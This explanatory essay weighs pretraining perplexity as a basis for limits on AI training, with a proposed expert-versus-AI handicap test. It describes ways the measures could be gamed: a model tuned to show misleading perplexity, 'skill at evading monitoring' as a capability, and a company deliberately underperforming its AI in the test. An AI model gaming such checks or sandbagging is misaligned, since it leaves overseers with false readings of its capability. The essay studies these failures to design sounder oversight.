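Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Testers take text that it has not seen, note the probabilities p it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, and calculate

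loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished program code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 for the point where models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

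Perplexity is useful for measuring progress because it needs no judge and, unlike an exam, has no top score that a model can reach. But humans aren't on the scale, so we can't tell from a model's loss of 0.76 how it compares with a mathematician. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit on perplexity can therefore limit how capable models become without, by itself, defining a distance from human ability.

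Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. His first objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's own index of general ability.

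| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either but is less capable than o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the index rose 10 points while the loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, matching o3 through pretraining alone would require a loss of about 0.84. This extrapolation relies on only two models, but the amount of reinforcement learning clearly matters a great deal.

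Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this effect from 19 downloadable models. Among models with equal perplexity, ability rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best downloadable models overall. Ability therefore grew about half as fast when perplexity did not improve (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

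Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change a model's perplexity without changing its ability, by changing how they train it or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

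Even honest figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 130 with an average of 0.62. Their total losses are 80 and 81, so they predict the passage about equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, but the companies would also have to use the same text. Each currently uses its own code, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

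Kaplan's third and last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, because an imperfect limit that somebody else checks could improve over time. But their argument is about slowing AI down, and it doesn't support using perplexity to measure distance from human ability.

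Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including general ability, skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Comparisons with people, such as TasteVal's, could form part of the last measure.

### A handicap match in research

A proper handicap match on open-ended work can be built from pieces that already exist. In the following design, the contestants have to find out why a small language model keeps failing at one kind of question and write a five-page report with a remedy and evidence for it.

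1. The expert gets 40 chip hours for experiments. The AI gets 40 in the first trial and fewer later on. Its token limit stays the same throughout, and both sides know the budgets before they start.
2. Every trial uses a new failure and a new expert, who earns a bonus for winning.
3. An editor puts both reports into the same format and removes phrases that give away the author.
4. Three judges read the reports separately, discuss them and then vote on which one they would act on. They have to choose one.
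5. If the AI wins, it gets half as many chip hours in the next trial. If it loses, it gets twice as many, up to 40. This is the GreenSpot staircase with halvings instead of stones.
6. After 24 trials, the testers fit a curve to the results.

The curve has the same form as METR's for time horizons. With a budget of B and a break-even budget of h, the AI wins with probability

B^β / (B^β + h^β)

The constant β sets how much each halving hurts. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

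| AI's chip hours | AI wins | Expert wins |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 3 |

The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at 7.7 hours. The 95% interval, which contains every break-even budget that fits the data nearly as well, runs from about 3 to 15 hours. The testers would report that this AI breaks even with these experts when it gets about a fifth as many experiments as they do, and that the true fraction is probably between a twelfth and two fifths.

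The design tolerates frequent random mistakes by human judges. Such mistakes shrink an Elo gap, but they don't move the break-even point, because two equally good reports still win half the time each. They do flatten the win-rate curve, so the testers need more trials. A single judge who is right 77% of the time requires about 3.4 times as many trials as a perfect judge. A majority of three such judges is right 87% of the time if their mistakes are independent, which reduces the factor to 1.9.

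Discussion should help too, since it made the safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agree more often. That study also kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. The testers should not do this, because they need close comparisons to find the break-even point.

### Where the design fails

A bias towards one side does move the break-even point. Suppose the judges prefer the AI's style and choose its report 60% of the time when the two reports are equally good. In the invented example, the true break-even budget would be about 9.7 hours instead of 7.7. Testers could check for this bias by having the editor rewrite some human reports in the AI's style and seeing whether they win more often.

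The design fails if the judges can't tell which report is better. The AI would then win about half of its trials at every budget, and the staircase would move up and down at random. The average budget might still look sensible, but the fitted curve would be almost flat and the interval would cover every budget. This could happen when the AI is far more capable than its judges, unless somebody can try both remedies and see which one works.

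There may also be no break-even point. If an AI wins without running any experiments, the testers can't increase this handicap further, so they would have to limit its tokens as well or let several experts compete against it. They couldn't simply add the experiment and token handicaps together, because an AI with fewer experiments may need more thinking to make up for them. An AI that lacks a necessary idea, however, could lose even with a thousand chip hours.

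A result from one kind of task is weak evidence about other kinds. In TasteVal, the multipliers on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. This design also gives contestants their problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose one, a skill at which the models that Hall and Myers tested mostly failed to beat the political scientist.

Money and time are also obstacles. At TasteVal's average of $9,123 per expert run, 24 trials would cost about $219,000, excluding the judges' pay. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours designing each task, so 24 new ones would take around 720 hours, and the testers would have to keep them secret to use them again.

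Finally, the design assumes that both sides want to win. The experts' bonus gives them a reason to, but if a low break-even budget meant that a company had to stop training larger models, the company would have a reason to enter its AI with poor instructions or tools. Outside testers would need enough access to the AI to look for better instructions or tools themselves.
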